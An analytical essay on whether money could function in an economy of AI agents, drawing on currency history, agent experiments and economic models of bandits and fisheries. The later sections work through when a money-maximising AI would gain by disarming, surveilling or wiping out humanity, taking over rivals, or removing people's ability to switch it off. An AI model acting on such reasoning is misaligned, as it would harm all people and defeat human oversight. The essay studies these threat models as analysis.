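In April 2026, shops and bus operators in Mogadishu began to refuse worn 1,000-shilling notes, the last shilling notes still in wide use, because of their condition, according to Radio Dalsan's *Last shilling standing* (2026). Dawan Africa's *Mogadishu traders ditch Somali shilling for dollars, mobile payments* (2026) reports that larger businesses refused them first, and smaller sellers followed because they could no longer restock with them. One shopkeeper told Radio Ergo (2026) that he had closed his shop because his suppliers wouldn't take the shillings he had saved.

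The model predicts this outcome once enough traders expect others to refuse the notes. The shilling had survived Somalia's two decades without a national government, which ended in 2012, and it collapsed only after that. People could also use dollars and mobile money, which made it easier to give up the old notes.

### Iraq's "Swiss" dinar

After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein's government lost control of the Kurdish north of Iraq. *The institutions of monetary policy* (King, 2004) describes what happened to the currency. In May 1993 Baghdad withdrew the 25-dinar note and gave people three weeks to swap it for a crudely printed replacement. People in the north, who held about five in every seven of the old notes, had no chance to swap them. They kept using the old notes and called them Swiss dinars because the printing plates had come from Switzerland.

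No government, central bank or legal tender law backed the Swiss dinar. But nobody had printed any since 1989, so the supply was fixed or slowly shrinking as notes wore out. Saddam's government increased the cash in circulation from 22 billion dinars at the end of 1991 to 584 billion four years later. By the time he fell in 2003, one Swiss dinar was worth about 300 of the dinars his government had issued.

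The Swiss dinar also rose against the dollar, from about 18 to the dollar in May 2002 to about 6 a year later, which scarcity doesn't explain. King thinks people expected the Kurdish area to stay separate from Saddam's Iraq and a new authority to honour the notes after his fall. The exchange rate moved with the price of a futures contract that paid out if Saddam lost power by the end of June 2003. Gulf News' *Kurds hoard dinars in anticipation of war* reports that some families believed the note would again be worth three dollars, which a Kurdish minister called an illusion. The families were wrong about the price, but the occupying powers did replace the notes, valuing each at 150 Saddam dinars.

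Iraq is weaker evidence than Somalia that money can rest on convention alone, because the prospect of a future state already supported the notes. The warehouse that would give a little bread for each token on the last day supports the tokens in the same way.

According to Shafaq News, some livestock traders in Iraq still quoted prices in Swiss dinars in 2026, even though the notes were no longer in use. Buyers multiply by 150 in their heads to get the price in today's money, so meat at "60 dinars" a kilogram costs 9,000.

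Money can evidently work for years without taxes, courts or a central bank, if people are used to accepting it and something limits the supply. Every user of these two currencies was human, so neither case proves that software could replace people. But a trader in the Kiyotaki–Wright model needs only something to sell, something it wants to buy, and an expectation about what other traders will do. Luther and White note that economists have already run versions of the model with artificial agents as the traders.

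### A battery company with nobody in it

In 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander described an economy without people in *Ascended Economy?*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice.

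Alexander removes these people one at a time. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them and a superintelligent program runs the firm, all of which could raise profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally he removes the mother, and the company instead sells batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could still build mines, roads and factories, and its growth figures could look healthy.

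He reduces the idea to two firms. One buys steel to make mining robots, and the other buys the robots to produce steel. They could fill the universe with steel and robots without anybody else wanting either.

Alexander then argues against his own scenario. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. Later companies sold to those companies, and so on, so every supply chain should end with a human customer. No customer wants a closed loop, so nobody would pay to create one. Similarly, if companies own companies that own other companies, the ultimate shareholders should be people. He isn't sure of this, and adds "(is this right?)".

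His history explains where demand came from, but it doesn't show that demand must keep coming from there. Alexander allows for some exceptions. A rich person might endow an automated charity that buys mathematical research forever. In a chain of a hundred companies, each might serve the next slightly badly, until the last one does little for anyone.

He also writes that a company that maximised shareholder value might be willing to destroy humanity if other parts of the automated economy "would pick up the slack as investors". Its shares would then keep their price, because other machines would buy them.

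*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) gives a reason to think a closed loop could spread without anyone paying for it. In its model, each machine uses electricity to produce output *f* and wears out after one period. The machine's software puts the first *h* units into new machines and leaves *f* − *h* for people to consume. If *f* is 3, a well-designed machine has an *h* of 1, which replaces the machine and leaves 2 units for people.

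Now suppose a software error produces a few machines with *h* = 1.01, which multiply 1% faster per generation. If nothing held them back, they would grow from one in a thousand machines to half of them in about 700 generations, and machines with a larger *h* could then displace them.

Prices can hold back machines that make too many copies of themselves if buyers know exactly what software each machine runs, because buyers then pay less for those machines. But if buyers see only an imperfect signal, prices fail to stop a small enough error in the software, because the market's penalty shrinks much faster than the copying advantage as errors get smaller. Ely and Szentes prove that, however good this imperfect signal is, in the only stable outcome machines make nothing but machines and humans consume nothing.

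The model contains no money, and people still own the electricity and the firms, so it doesn't describe an economy of independent AIs. But it weakens Alexander's claim that loops would form only by accident, since even a tiny loop formed by accident could grow until it took over.

### Who would the customers be?

One of Alexander's readers objected that managers and investors are replaceable but consumers are not, and couldn't see how an economy without outputs would come to exist. One could similarly object that there is no reason to run a factory with no human customers.

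But any agent can be a customer if it has a goal that goods can serve and a budget to pay for them. For example, three AIs might have different owners, or none. The first has a power station and wants telescopes to study the stars. The second makes telescopes and wants chips to search for prime numbers. The third makes chips and wants electricity. No two can barter, because none wants what its customer makes. Money solves this problem for them as it does for people. If all three accept the same token, the first can pay the second, the second can pay the third, and the third can pay the first.

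A money-maximiser could sell to these AIs and spend the proceeds. If its goal is purchasing power over electricity and chips, nothing in that goal distinguishes them from human sellers. Unlike the programs that Branwen imagined trading with each other all day to fake a market, these AIs give up real goods.

It matters that the AIs want different things. Copies of one AI with one goal could divide up their resources by command and would have little need for prices. In an economy made up entirely of money-maximisers, each would want to sell more than it bought, which they can't all do. They would buy power and spare parts to keep themselves running, as the steel and robot companies do, but none would want to buy anything for its own sake. A money-maximiser is therefore better off among AIs that care about something other than money.

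AIs might also need money less than people do. King mentions a theory that people use money because they don't know each other's credit history. AIs with complete and trustworthy records could track who owed what instead. That tally would closely resemble bank deposits, which are also records of debt. But a utility function defined only in terms of dollars might not count it.

### What AI agents do when they can trade

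In *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang tested whether AI agents would start to trade without being told to. They put six agents into each of 24 small simulated worlds, using GPT and DeepSeek models. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a little for each call to its model, and dropped out when it ran out. Without earning more, it would last less than 13 of the 25 days. Agents could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving one of the three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day. They could also send messages, vote for leaders and transfer energy to each other.

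In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers totalling about 135 units, roughly a seventh of the energy they earned. The transfers included 18 loans that the borrower repaid within a day. Thirty-four transfers went to agents that had too little energy for the next daily charge, and 30 of those agents survived it. But in two of the worlds, nobody transferred anything. Some candidates for leader promised puzzles in return for votes.

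Production seemed to matter. In a separate world with no puzzles to solve, the agents exchanged 83 messages but made no transfers, although they still had energy to give. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one world.

In four worlds, Zhang and Shang made energy symbolic. Agents could see their balances and transfer energy, but running out had no effect. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. The agents still competed for puzzles and traded votes for them.

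Zhang and Shang weren't studying currencies, but symbolic energy is much like a banknote because it can be transferred and has no use of its own. The agents didn't turn it into money, which fits Luther and White's view that useless tokens need somebody to launch them. The energy that kept agents running was more like the cigarettes used as money in prison camps, but the agents mostly gave or lent it and didn't use it to buy goods at a price. They had also learned from human writing, which is full of loans and elections, so we can't tell from the experiment whether AIs would invent such things for themselves.

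Other researchers assume that people will design the currency. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two personal AI assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for a payment in a currency made for AI agents, which it later spends on something its user wants more. A separate currency might also stop a crash among agents from spreading to everyone else.

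Tomašev and colleagues think an agent economy completely sealed off from the human one "would be useless". That is true for the assistants, which want holidays only on behalf of their users, but it wouldn't be for the AI with the power station, which wants telescopes whether or not any people are left.

### Whose money is it?

AI agents can already handle money, as the trading models in Alpha Arena do. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could use a web browser by typing and clicking as a person does. But an agent that can spend from an account doesn't own what is in it. The legal owner is a person or an organisation such as a company.

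Legal systems have long restricted who can own things. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how only registered citizens in ancient Athens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Hadfield and Koh point out that there is no comparable system for identifying and registering AI agents. Lawmakers could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for what it does. Or they could make agents legal persons, as they did with corporations. An agent could then sue and be sued, and would need assets of its own that a court could seize.

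Hadfield and Koh see problems with the first option because courts seldom hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee, and an agent told to "go make $1 million" may take many such actions. The second option would give AIs property that belonged to no human, which an AI-only economy would need.

An AI might also control money without legally owning it. Alexander imagines a ride-sharing app with no company behind it, which takes payment in Bitcoin and offers part of its income to anyone who supplies the computing power to run it. The police could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running as long as others found it profitable to supply that power. Even if a court refused to recognise the app's claim to its Bitcoin, its suppliers might still accept the Bitcoin as payment.

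### How long would it need people?

The legal part of money's current dependence on people looks the easiest to remove. A legislature could end it with one statute, and a powerful AI might ignore the law altogether. Somalis traded in shillings for years without national courts to settle who owned the money.

The dependence on human work is much stronger. Machines can't yet mine, refine, build and repair everything they run on. If everyone vanished tomorrow, the power would soon fail, and an AI's money would buy nothing because there would be nothing for sale. This dependence will last until machines can run the whole supply chain and replace themselves as they wear out. Nobody knows when that will be, but it is an engineering problem, and no economic principle guarantees that it will stay unsolved.

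People also own nearly everything, so for now they are the only customers with much to spend. That would change gradually as AIs acquired property or gained control of it.

The currency might not have to change. AIs that were used to accepting dollars could go on accepting them after there were no Americans left, as Somalis kept accepting shillings after their government collapsed. They would need a ledger in which none of them could inflate the supply of dollars.

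Designers could make the AI permanently dependent on people by writing them into its goal, for instance by telling it to maximise what *human beings* would freely give for its money. They would then have to define "human" and "freely" well enough to withstand an AI looking for an easier way to meet the definitions. Any protection would come from those definitions, because money itself doesn't require human users.

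For any other purchasing-power goal, people are necessary only until AIs can supply one another. Before then, *W*, the AI's expected score without human society, is close to zero, but it rises as more AIs have goods to sell. If the AI expects a score of 100 with people, less 20 points for keeping them, it has a reason to keep them until *W* reaches 80. It also has a reason to help other AIs start selling goods long before that, because every new seller that accepts its money makes it richer.

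## What is money worth when one AI owns almost everything?

A money-maximiser could keep people alive and its currency sound, and still make its money useless by acquiring almost everything that money could buy. Suppose a town has 100 sacks of flour and nothing else worth buying. The AI has 1,000 tokens and flour costs 10 tokens a sack, so it could buy all of it. But it never spends its tokens, because its customers pay it in flour for repairing their mill.

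| Sacks the AI owns | Its recorded wealth, in tokens | Sacks its tokens can still buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 50 |
| 99 | 1,990 | 1 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0 |

If the AI owns a share *s* of all goods, its money can buy at most the remaining 1 − *s*. When it owns 99%, it can buy at most one hundredth of the town's flour, and when it owns everything it can buy nothing, although its recorded wealth is then at its highest.

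Economic growth can delay the point at which an AI runs out of things to buy. If an economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times the size of the entire original economy, so an AI that owned the other 99% could still find plenty to buy. Growth wouldn't help an AI that owned everything, because there would be nothing left for it to buy from anyone else.

Whether an AI would stop acquiring property while others still owned some depends on its goal, and on what happens to money, trade and prices as one owner takes over. Researchers have studied each of these, though not with AI in mind.

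### Money as a record of favours

*The Technological Role of Fiat Money* (Kocherlakota, 1998) describes John, who has apples and wants bananas, and Paul, who wants apples but has no bananas. Paul pays John for the apples, and John uses the money to buy bananas from George. The money is useless in itself and only lets George know that John has given somebody apples. If George could look that up, he could give John the bananas without any payment, and somebody else could later do the same for George.

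Kocherlakota takes three standard models of money, including Samuelson's overlapping generations model. In each, he removes the money and lets everybody know the full history of transactions. People can still reach any outcome they could reach with money, without any new power to enforce bargains. In the bread town, the young could check whether an old person had fed the previous generation, and refuse bread to anyone who hadn't. Everyone would then have a reason to give up five loaves when young, and the town would no longer need its tokens.

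*Money is Memory* (1996), the technical version of the argument, proves that in a large class of economies, people with full records can reach any outcome that people with money can. The reverse isn't always true, and Dentler's lecture notes, also titled *Money Is Memory* (2026), give an example from a Kiyotaki–Wright-type model, where money is only a limited form of memory.

These results are about separate people, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. An AI that owned everything wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. In explaining one of his assumptions, Kocherlakota notes that if an outside power could enforce the allocation of goods in the economies he studies, neither money nor memory would make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. A sole owner with its own robots would be such a power. It would need an inventory to know where its flour was, but it could send the flour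 to its bakery without paying itself.

Money does have one advantage over perfect records, which is privacy. In Kocherlakota's example, an insurer who can see all of a customer's medical purchases might infer an inherited risk of heart disease and refuse cover. So money might stay useful among several owners with something to hide, but a sole owner has nobody to hide anything from.

A money-maximiser still wouldn't give money up, because it wants money for its own sake. If better records might replace its tokens, an AI that wanted purchasing power would have a reason to keep records from improving.

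### Why trade can freeze

Most people may be unable to buy much long before one owner has everything. *When does inequality freeze an economy?* (Jerico, Landes and colleagues, 2016) models an economy where each person has a fixed amount of wealth, partly in goods and partly in cash. At each step, the simulation picks a good and a possible buyer at random, and the sale goes through whenever the buyer has enough cash. Nobody can borrow, and prices never change.

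Wealth in the model follows a Pareto distribution, in which the share of people with more than *c* is proportional to *c*^(−β). A smaller β means more inequality, and trade stops as β falls towards 1.

In the simplest case, the population is very large and all goods have the same low price. Let *C* be everyone's total wealth and *G* the part of it that consists of goods. The proportion of attempted sales that succeed is then roughly

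(*G*/*C*) × β/(β − 1) × [β(1 − *G*/*C*)]^(1/(β − 1)).

If total wealth is 20% more than the value of the goods, this gives the following results.

| β | Richest 1%'s share of all wealth | Attempted sales that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 16% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 0.16% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 0.00004% |

Poorer people spend their cash on goods whenever they get the chance, until they can't afford anything else. The cash collects among the richest, who are so few that a random offer almost never reaches one of them.

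Jerico and colleagues estimate that β was 1.43 in the United States in 1917 and has since returned to about that level. With the same ratio of wealth to goods, the formula implies that about one in ten attempted sales would succeed. They suggest that rising inequality explains why American money has been changing hands more slowly. Their evidence, that the two trends moved together, is weak because low interest rates also give people less reason to put their cash to use.

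The model leaves out price changes and credit. Jerico and colleagues doubt that either would help for long, because falling prices favour whoever has the most cash, and poor borrowers would have to pay interest to rich lenders. They argue this in words, without adding either to the model.

Sales fail in this model because the buyer has no cash. An AI with nearly all the cash could still buy whatever anyone offered it, but it would struggle to sell. So the freeze is a bigger threat to an AI that maximises profit than to one that maximises purchasing power. The AI could restart trade by giving people money, though the gift would be deducted from its profit. Extra cash for the poorest in the model changes hands many times before it returns to the richest.

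### What would the fortune sell for?

A large fortune can also be worth less than its recorded value. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, point out that a market price applies only to a very small sale. A larger sale pushes the price down, so 10% of a company is worth less than ten times as much as 1% of it. In normal conditions, selling *Q* shares lowers the price by a fraction of about

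*I* = *Y*σ√(*Q*/*V*),

where σ is the typical daily movement in the price, *V* is the number of shares that people trade in a day, and *Y* is a constant somewhere near 1. The first shares fetch more than the last, so the seller gets about 1 − ⅔*I* of the holding's market value.

Suppose a share price typically moves by 2% a day and the AI gradually sells nine times the usual daily volume. If *Y* is 1, the price falls by about 6%, and the AI gets 96% of the value its accounts showed for those shares.

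The square root in this formula has strong support. Sato and Kanazawa (2024) tested it in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* using data from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over nearly eight years. The average exponent across 2,299 individual-stock datasets was 0.489, and a simulation with an exponent of exactly one half gave the same average.

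A 4% loss is small, but the formula only works for sales that move the price by less than about 20%. An AI that owns almost everything can't sell it for more than the buyers have. If a town's property is worth a million tokens at the latest prices and the AI owns 99% of it, the AI's share is valued at 990,000 tokens, but everyone else could offer at most 10,000 tokens' worth of property for it. As with the gold in Fort Knox, there are no buyers for all of it at the latest prices.

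An AI that maximises mark-to-market wealth can exploit this mistake. Buying pushes prices up, so an investor building a large position appears to profit on what it already holds, as Caccioli and colleagues warn. The AI could raise its score by paying absurd prices for a few more shares.

### Japan's untraded bonds

The Japanese government bond market has a dominant owner. By the end of September 2022 the Bank of Japan, the country's central bank, owned 536 trillion yen of the 1,066 trillion outstanding, or 50.26%, according to a report on Nordot, a Japanese news platform. Bloomberg put the bank's share of the ten-year bonds that underlie futures contracts at 67%.

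In October 2022, nobody traded Japan's benchmark ten-year government bond for four sessions in a row. Business Recorder reports that this hadn't happened since newly issued ten-year bonds became the benchmark in 1999. Bloomberg's *Not a Single Japan 10-Year Bond Traded Tuesday* (2018) reports a single day without an exchange trade in March 2018, when the Bank of Japan owned more than 40% of the market.

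Ownership was part of the reason, but the Bank was also offering to buy unlimited amounts of ten-year bonds at a fixed price, to keep their yield (the annual return to a buyer) from rising above 0.25%. Investors expected yields to rise, so they had little reason to buy bonds from each other at that price.

Fukuma, Kitamura and colleagues at the Bank (2024) later tried to separate the two causes in *The Impact of Quantitative and Qualitative Easing and Yield Curve Control*. They found that the Bank's growing holdings and its continuous fixed-price offers each reduced trading. Its purchases usually increased trading, but reduced it once the Bank's share passed a threshold. In an earlier working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Han and Seneviratne also found evidence that, beyond certain thresholds, the scarcity of bonds could outweigh the other effects of the purchases.

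Later events suggest that one owner can hold about half of a market without stopping trade. Kyodo's *Japan household assets at end of March up 7.1% on year* (2026) reports that the Bank of Japan still held 47.9% of government bonds at the end of March 2026. But the Bank had abandoned its cap on yields and was buying less, and a review by the Bank of Japan (2026) reports that the market has been working steadily better.

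Recorded wealth can drift far from market value, as it has in the Bank of Japan's accounts. At the end of March 2026, the Bank's bonds were worth 45.4 trillion yen less on the market than in its books, according to Jiji Press' *BOJ’s Latent Losses on JGB Holdings Hit Record 45 T. Yen* (2026). The Bank generally keeps bonds until the government repays them, so it doesn't count the difference as a loss. Bloomberg's *Tokyo’s Broken Bond Market Needs More Than BOJ Tweaks to Heal* describes how the Bank's holdings of benchmark bonds briefly exceeded the amount in existence in 2022, apparently because it had lent bonds out.

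If an AI owned nearly everything, people who sold it their last few possessions could spend the money almost nowhere except with the AI, whereas people who sold bonds to the Bank of Japan could buy many things the Bank didn't own. The AI's money would work like company store tokens, and people would accept it only if they expected the AI to give them something for it.

### Would the AI stop in time?

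The best share for the AI to own depends on which kind of money or wealth it maximises.

| What the AI maximises | Best share of all goods to own | What it does as it nears 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Units of a currency | Any | Collects or prints more units, whoever owns the goods |
| Mark-to-market wealth, at the last recorded prices | 100% | Goes on |
| Mark-to-market wealth, at recent prices only | Just under 100% | Leaves others a little to trade |
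| What it could buy from others | 50% or less | Stops, or gives goods back |
| Everything it owns or could buy | 100% | Goes on, and takes goods when that is easier than buying them |
| Share of all wealth | 100% | Goes on |
| Profit over all future periods | Below 100% | Leaves its customers enough to spend |

If designers insist on valuing assets at recent market prices, the AI has to leave some trade going, but very little. Suppose a mill has 1,000 shares. The AI can own 999 of them and leave the last one to two neighbours, who sell it back and forth. If one of them pays 10 tokens for it, the AI's shares count as 9,990 tokens. The AI could raise that to 999,000 by lending the buyer 1,000 tokens to pay for the share.

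Purchasing power is the most hopeful goal for people, but only if it means what the AI could buy from others. In the flour example, the AI already has enough tokens for every sack, so its score is highest when it owns no flour at all. More realistically, it would have to raise the money by selling goods of its own. If it owns a share *s* of all goods, it can afford at most *s* at current prices, and the others have only 1 − *s* to sell. Its score is the smaller of these:

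min(*s*, 1 − *s*).

The AI's score is highest when it owns 50% of the world. An AI that owned 99% could raise its score from 1% to 50% by giving away almost half of the world. This gives the AI a reason not to own everything, but it limits only what the AI owns. The AI might still control the courts and the police.

Purchasing power could also mean everything the AI owns plus everything it could buy. If there were 100 sacks of flour, an AI that owned 50 and could afford the other 50 would have as much purchasing power as one that owned all 100. It would have no preference between the two situations if it could always rely on the sellers. But if they might refuse to sell a tenth of their flour, an AI that owned half could count on only 95 sacks, so it would rather own everything.

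This second meaning is closer to what people usually mean by wealth, since someone with a full larder is better off than someone with the same amount of cash and an empty one. It also makes money just one way of getting goods, so the AI would stop using money once controlling goods directly was easier, as it would if its goal had shifted to real resources.

A profit goal makes the AI stop short of owning everything only if future sales count, since it then needs customers who can pay.

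### If there are several owners

Money could still be useful if more than one powerful owner remains. People who expect money to outlast the arrival of superintelligent AI argue that resources will still be scarce, so owners who want different things can use prices to settle who gets them. A high price for electricity gives each owner a reason to use less of it, even if none of them knows what the others want it for. On this view, money loses its purpose only if a single system plans the whole economy.

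The model of frozen trade fits this view better than its title suggests. In the model, sales succeed more often when the buyer is rich, so the few who have nearly all the cash can keep trading with each other after everyone else has stopped.

Sceptics doubt that several owners would last. The first superintelligent AI might take control before it had a rival, or rivals might merge into one system that pursued a compromise between their goals. A money-maximiser that cared about what it could buy from others would have a reason to refuse to merge, because it would lose its trading partners. But it might not be strong enough to refuse, and an AI that wanted the largest share of all wealth would prefer to take over its rivals.

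If several owners remained, money could stay useful even if those few owned nearly everything. But none of them would have to be human. If three AIs each owned a third of the world, each would still have the other two thirds to buy, and people would own nothing.

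## Would keeping people be worth the cost to it?

Even if only people would accept the AI's money or have anything to sell for it, the AI might not preserve them, because those who live off a resource sometimes destroy it. Ranchers keep a breeding herd, but whalers hunted some species almost to extinction. Economists studying dictators and fish have worked out when each choice is more profitable, and their reasoning also applies to an AI that lives off a human economy.

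### The bandit who settles down

Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who ruled much of China in the 1920s, taxed his subjects but also used his army to defeat a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) explains why. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, so his victims have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit, who robs the same people every year and lets nobody else rob them, does better by taking only part of what they make. He also has a reason to stop his victims from killing each other, because they all pay him taxes.

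Suppose people produce 100 sacks of flour a year if nobody taxes them, and 100(1 − *t*) sacks at a tax rate of *t*. The bandit then collects 100*t*(1 − *t*) sacks.

| Tax rate | Sacks produced | Sacks the bandit takes | Sacks people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bandit gets the most revenue by taking 50% of output. At that rate, output is half what it would be without him, and people keep a quarter of what they would otherwise have had. He takes no more than 50% because a larger share would reduce his revenue, not because he cares about their welfare.

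The same is true of what he spends on them. At a 50% tax rate he gets half of any extra output, so he pays for a public project only if it adds at least two sacks for every sack it costs. If a drainage scheme cost 10 sacks and raised output by 15, his subjects would want it, but he would refuse because he would get back only 7.5.

A ruler who also earns an income in the market has a reason to tax less. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a ruling group with a large enough share of market income won't redistribute anything to itself. The proof was meant for democratic majorities, but an AI that owned businesses would be in a similar position if those businesses depended on people's work. In the flour example, an AI that earned a third of all market income would set the tax at 25%, and one that earned half would set it at zero. If the AI's share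 grew beyond half, people would still pay no tax, but their own share would keep shrinking, until at 90% for the AI they would have 10 sacks.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's argument treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. This objection is weaker here because an AI that maximises money fits Olson's assumption better than any dictator has.

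But keeping the victims isn't always profitable. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond their own food to make up for the work of guarding them. If policing the flour producers used up 30 sacks a year and the AI could collect at most 25, it would lose by ruling them.

Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison also fits because a rancher decides how many cattle to keep and when to sell them.

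### Why an owner might kill the last whale

Fish stocks often collapse because nobody owns them, so each crew takes what it can before the others do. Economists once thought that private ownership would solve this. An influential 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery concluded that a sole owner would never reduce a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however impatient the owner was.

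In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark showed that wiping out a species can be more profitable than preserving it. Suppose a company owns a stock of whales worth 100, which grows by 3% a year. If it keeps the whales, it can sell 3 worth of them every year. If it kills them all and invests the proceeds at 10%, it gets 10 every year, so an owner who cares only about profit would kill them.

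Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, set out the reasoning more exactly. Let *x* be the number of whales, *G* the number the ocean can support, and *r* their growth rate when there are few of them. The population grows by *rx*(1 − *x*/*G*) a year, so one more whale adds

*r*(1 − 2*x*/*G*)

to the yearly growth. If it costs the same to catch a whale however many there are, the owner should leave whales in the sea until this equals the discount rate, δ, which measures how much less the owner values income a year later. The rate is often set by what the money could earn elsewhere.

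Suppose the ocean can support 60,000 whales and their maximum growth rate, *r*, is 3%. An owner with a discount rate of 1% keeps 20,000 of them, and one with a rate of 2% keeps 10,000. At 10%, the owner keeps none, because even the whales' fastest growth is below the discount rate. Clark's own condition for keeping none is stricter and requires the discount rate to be more than twice *r*, but 10% meets that too.

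For extinction to pay, the last whales must also be worth catching. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) shows that extinction never pays if the cost of each catch rises without limit as the animals become scarce. Suppose a fish sells for 10, a day's fishing costs 50, and a crew catches one in every thousand of the remaining fish each day. Once fewer than 5,000 fish are left, a day's catch sells for less than the day's fishing costs. Fish that swim in dense schools, like the Peruvian anchovy, may stay easy to catch to the end.

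A species can also die out after hunting stops, if too few animals are left to sustain it. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) finds that when a species has a minimum sustainable population, an owner who starts with a small enough stock does best to hunt it to extinction, whatever the discount rate. A human economy that relied on many specialised trades might also have a minimum size.

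Economists still disagree about how often real fisheries meet Clark's conditions. In 2007, Grafton and colleagues reported evidence that owners would keep large stocks even at high discount rates. Clark, Munro and Sumaila replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* (2010) that fears of extinction were "not baseless". Grafton and colleagues answered in a comment that one can't presume an owner would exterminate even a very slow-growing species. Neither side disputed that extinction can be profitable in principle. They disagreed largely about how quickly fishing gets harder as fish become scarce, which affects how much an owner would gain by catching the last ones.

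### What the whaler has that the AI may lack

Jeremy Cherfas, who reported on the International Whaling Commission, couldn't understand why whalers had nearly destroyed their own livelihood until he read Clark. Clark explains that money in the bank grows faster than whale populations, so a whaler can hunt until there is no profit left, then take the money and move on to another resource, such as tropical timber.

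A whaler can hunt whales to extinction and still spend the proceeds at banks and timber merchants, because the money's value doesn't depend on whales. But a money-maximiser that stripped and destroyed the human economy might have nobody left to accept its money.

So destroying the source of its income pays only if the AI can first move its wealth into something that will still count towards its goal. Let *y* be what people add to its score each year, after the cost of keeping them, and let *S* be what it could take from them all at once. Let λ be the fraction of *S* that would still count once they were gone. If people would otherwise last indefinitely, keeping them is worth *y*/δ, so the AI gains by liquidating the human economy only if

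λ*S* > *y*/δ.

With the whaler's numbers (*y* = 3, *S* = 100 and δ = 10%), keeping people is worth 30, so liquidation is worth more if λ is above 30%. For the whaler, λ is 100%. For an AI that wants purchasing power and can buy only from people, λ is zero, so it should keep them however impatient it is, provided they bring in more than they cost.

An AI that adds up its profits year by year is closer to the whaler. If it makes a profit of 100 this year and its money becomes worthless next year, the 100 still counts toward its total. Unless its goal also requires the money to keep its value, λ is 100% and Clark's result applies in full.

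### What could tip the balance

People might switch the AI off, which lowers the value of keeping them. If the chance of this is *h* a year, keeping them is worth about *y*/(δ + *h*). They might also defeat an attack, so if an attack fails with probability *k* and failure leaves the AI with nothing, liquidation is worth (1 − *k*)λ*S*.

Here is how each change affects the example, with everything else left as it was.

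| Case | Keeping people is worth | Liquidation pays if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 30 | 30% |
| A discount rate of 2% | 150 | Never |
| A discount rate of 30% | 10 | 10% |
| Policing people costs an extra 2 a year | 10 | 10% |
| A 2% chance each year that people switch it off | 25 | 25% |
| An attack would fail half the time | 30 | 60% |

The AI's time horizon matters in the same way as its discount rate. Olson points out that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. In the example, even an AI that didn't discount the future would need more than 33 years to collect 100 at 3 a year. If it expected its developers to replace it next year, and its goal counted only what it earned before then, it would have a roving bandit's incentives.

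A long horizon may not be enough to keep the economy healthy, because people also have to believe that the AI has one. Olson argues that an absolute ruler can't make fully credible promises, since no court can hold the ruler to them. People who feared that the AI would one day take their savings would invest less, which would lower *y* and make them less worth keeping.

The cost of substitutes determines λ. Suppose the AI could spend part of what it seized on replacing people with other AIs that accepted its money and had goods to sell. If this cost 80, λ would be 20% and the AI would keep people. If better technology cut the cost to 60, λ would be 40% and the AI would replace them. The AI could develop and test its substitutes while it was still treating people well, since extinction is irreversible and it would lose little by waiting a few years. People might therefore learn very little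 from decades of good behaviour about what the AI would do once it had an alternative.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the Sun's output. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this figure but argues that a low price is no reason to buy something, and that the AI would have to prefer keeping people to everything else it could do with that power. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, using the example of the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who won't hand over $77 just because he has $170 billion.

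A money-maximiser that needs people to accept its money has a reason to pay to keep them. Once it has a good substitute for them, the low cost of keeping people is not enough to protect them.

Having something to sell would not help people much either, because an AI might gain more by taking their land and sunlight than by buying what people make with these. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but Yudkowsky argues that this assumes both countries go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work no longer always covered the cost of their hay.

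The risk of being switched off gives the AI a reason to control people, but not always to kill them. In the example, a 2% yearly risk lowers the value of keeping people from 30 to 25, so the AI would pay up to 5 to remove it. If λ is zero, killing everyone would also end the income, so the AI would do better to remove the risk by disarming people and watching them closely, though this could make their lives much worse.

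People might not wait for that. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that, under today's law, humans and AIs will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. So both attack, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

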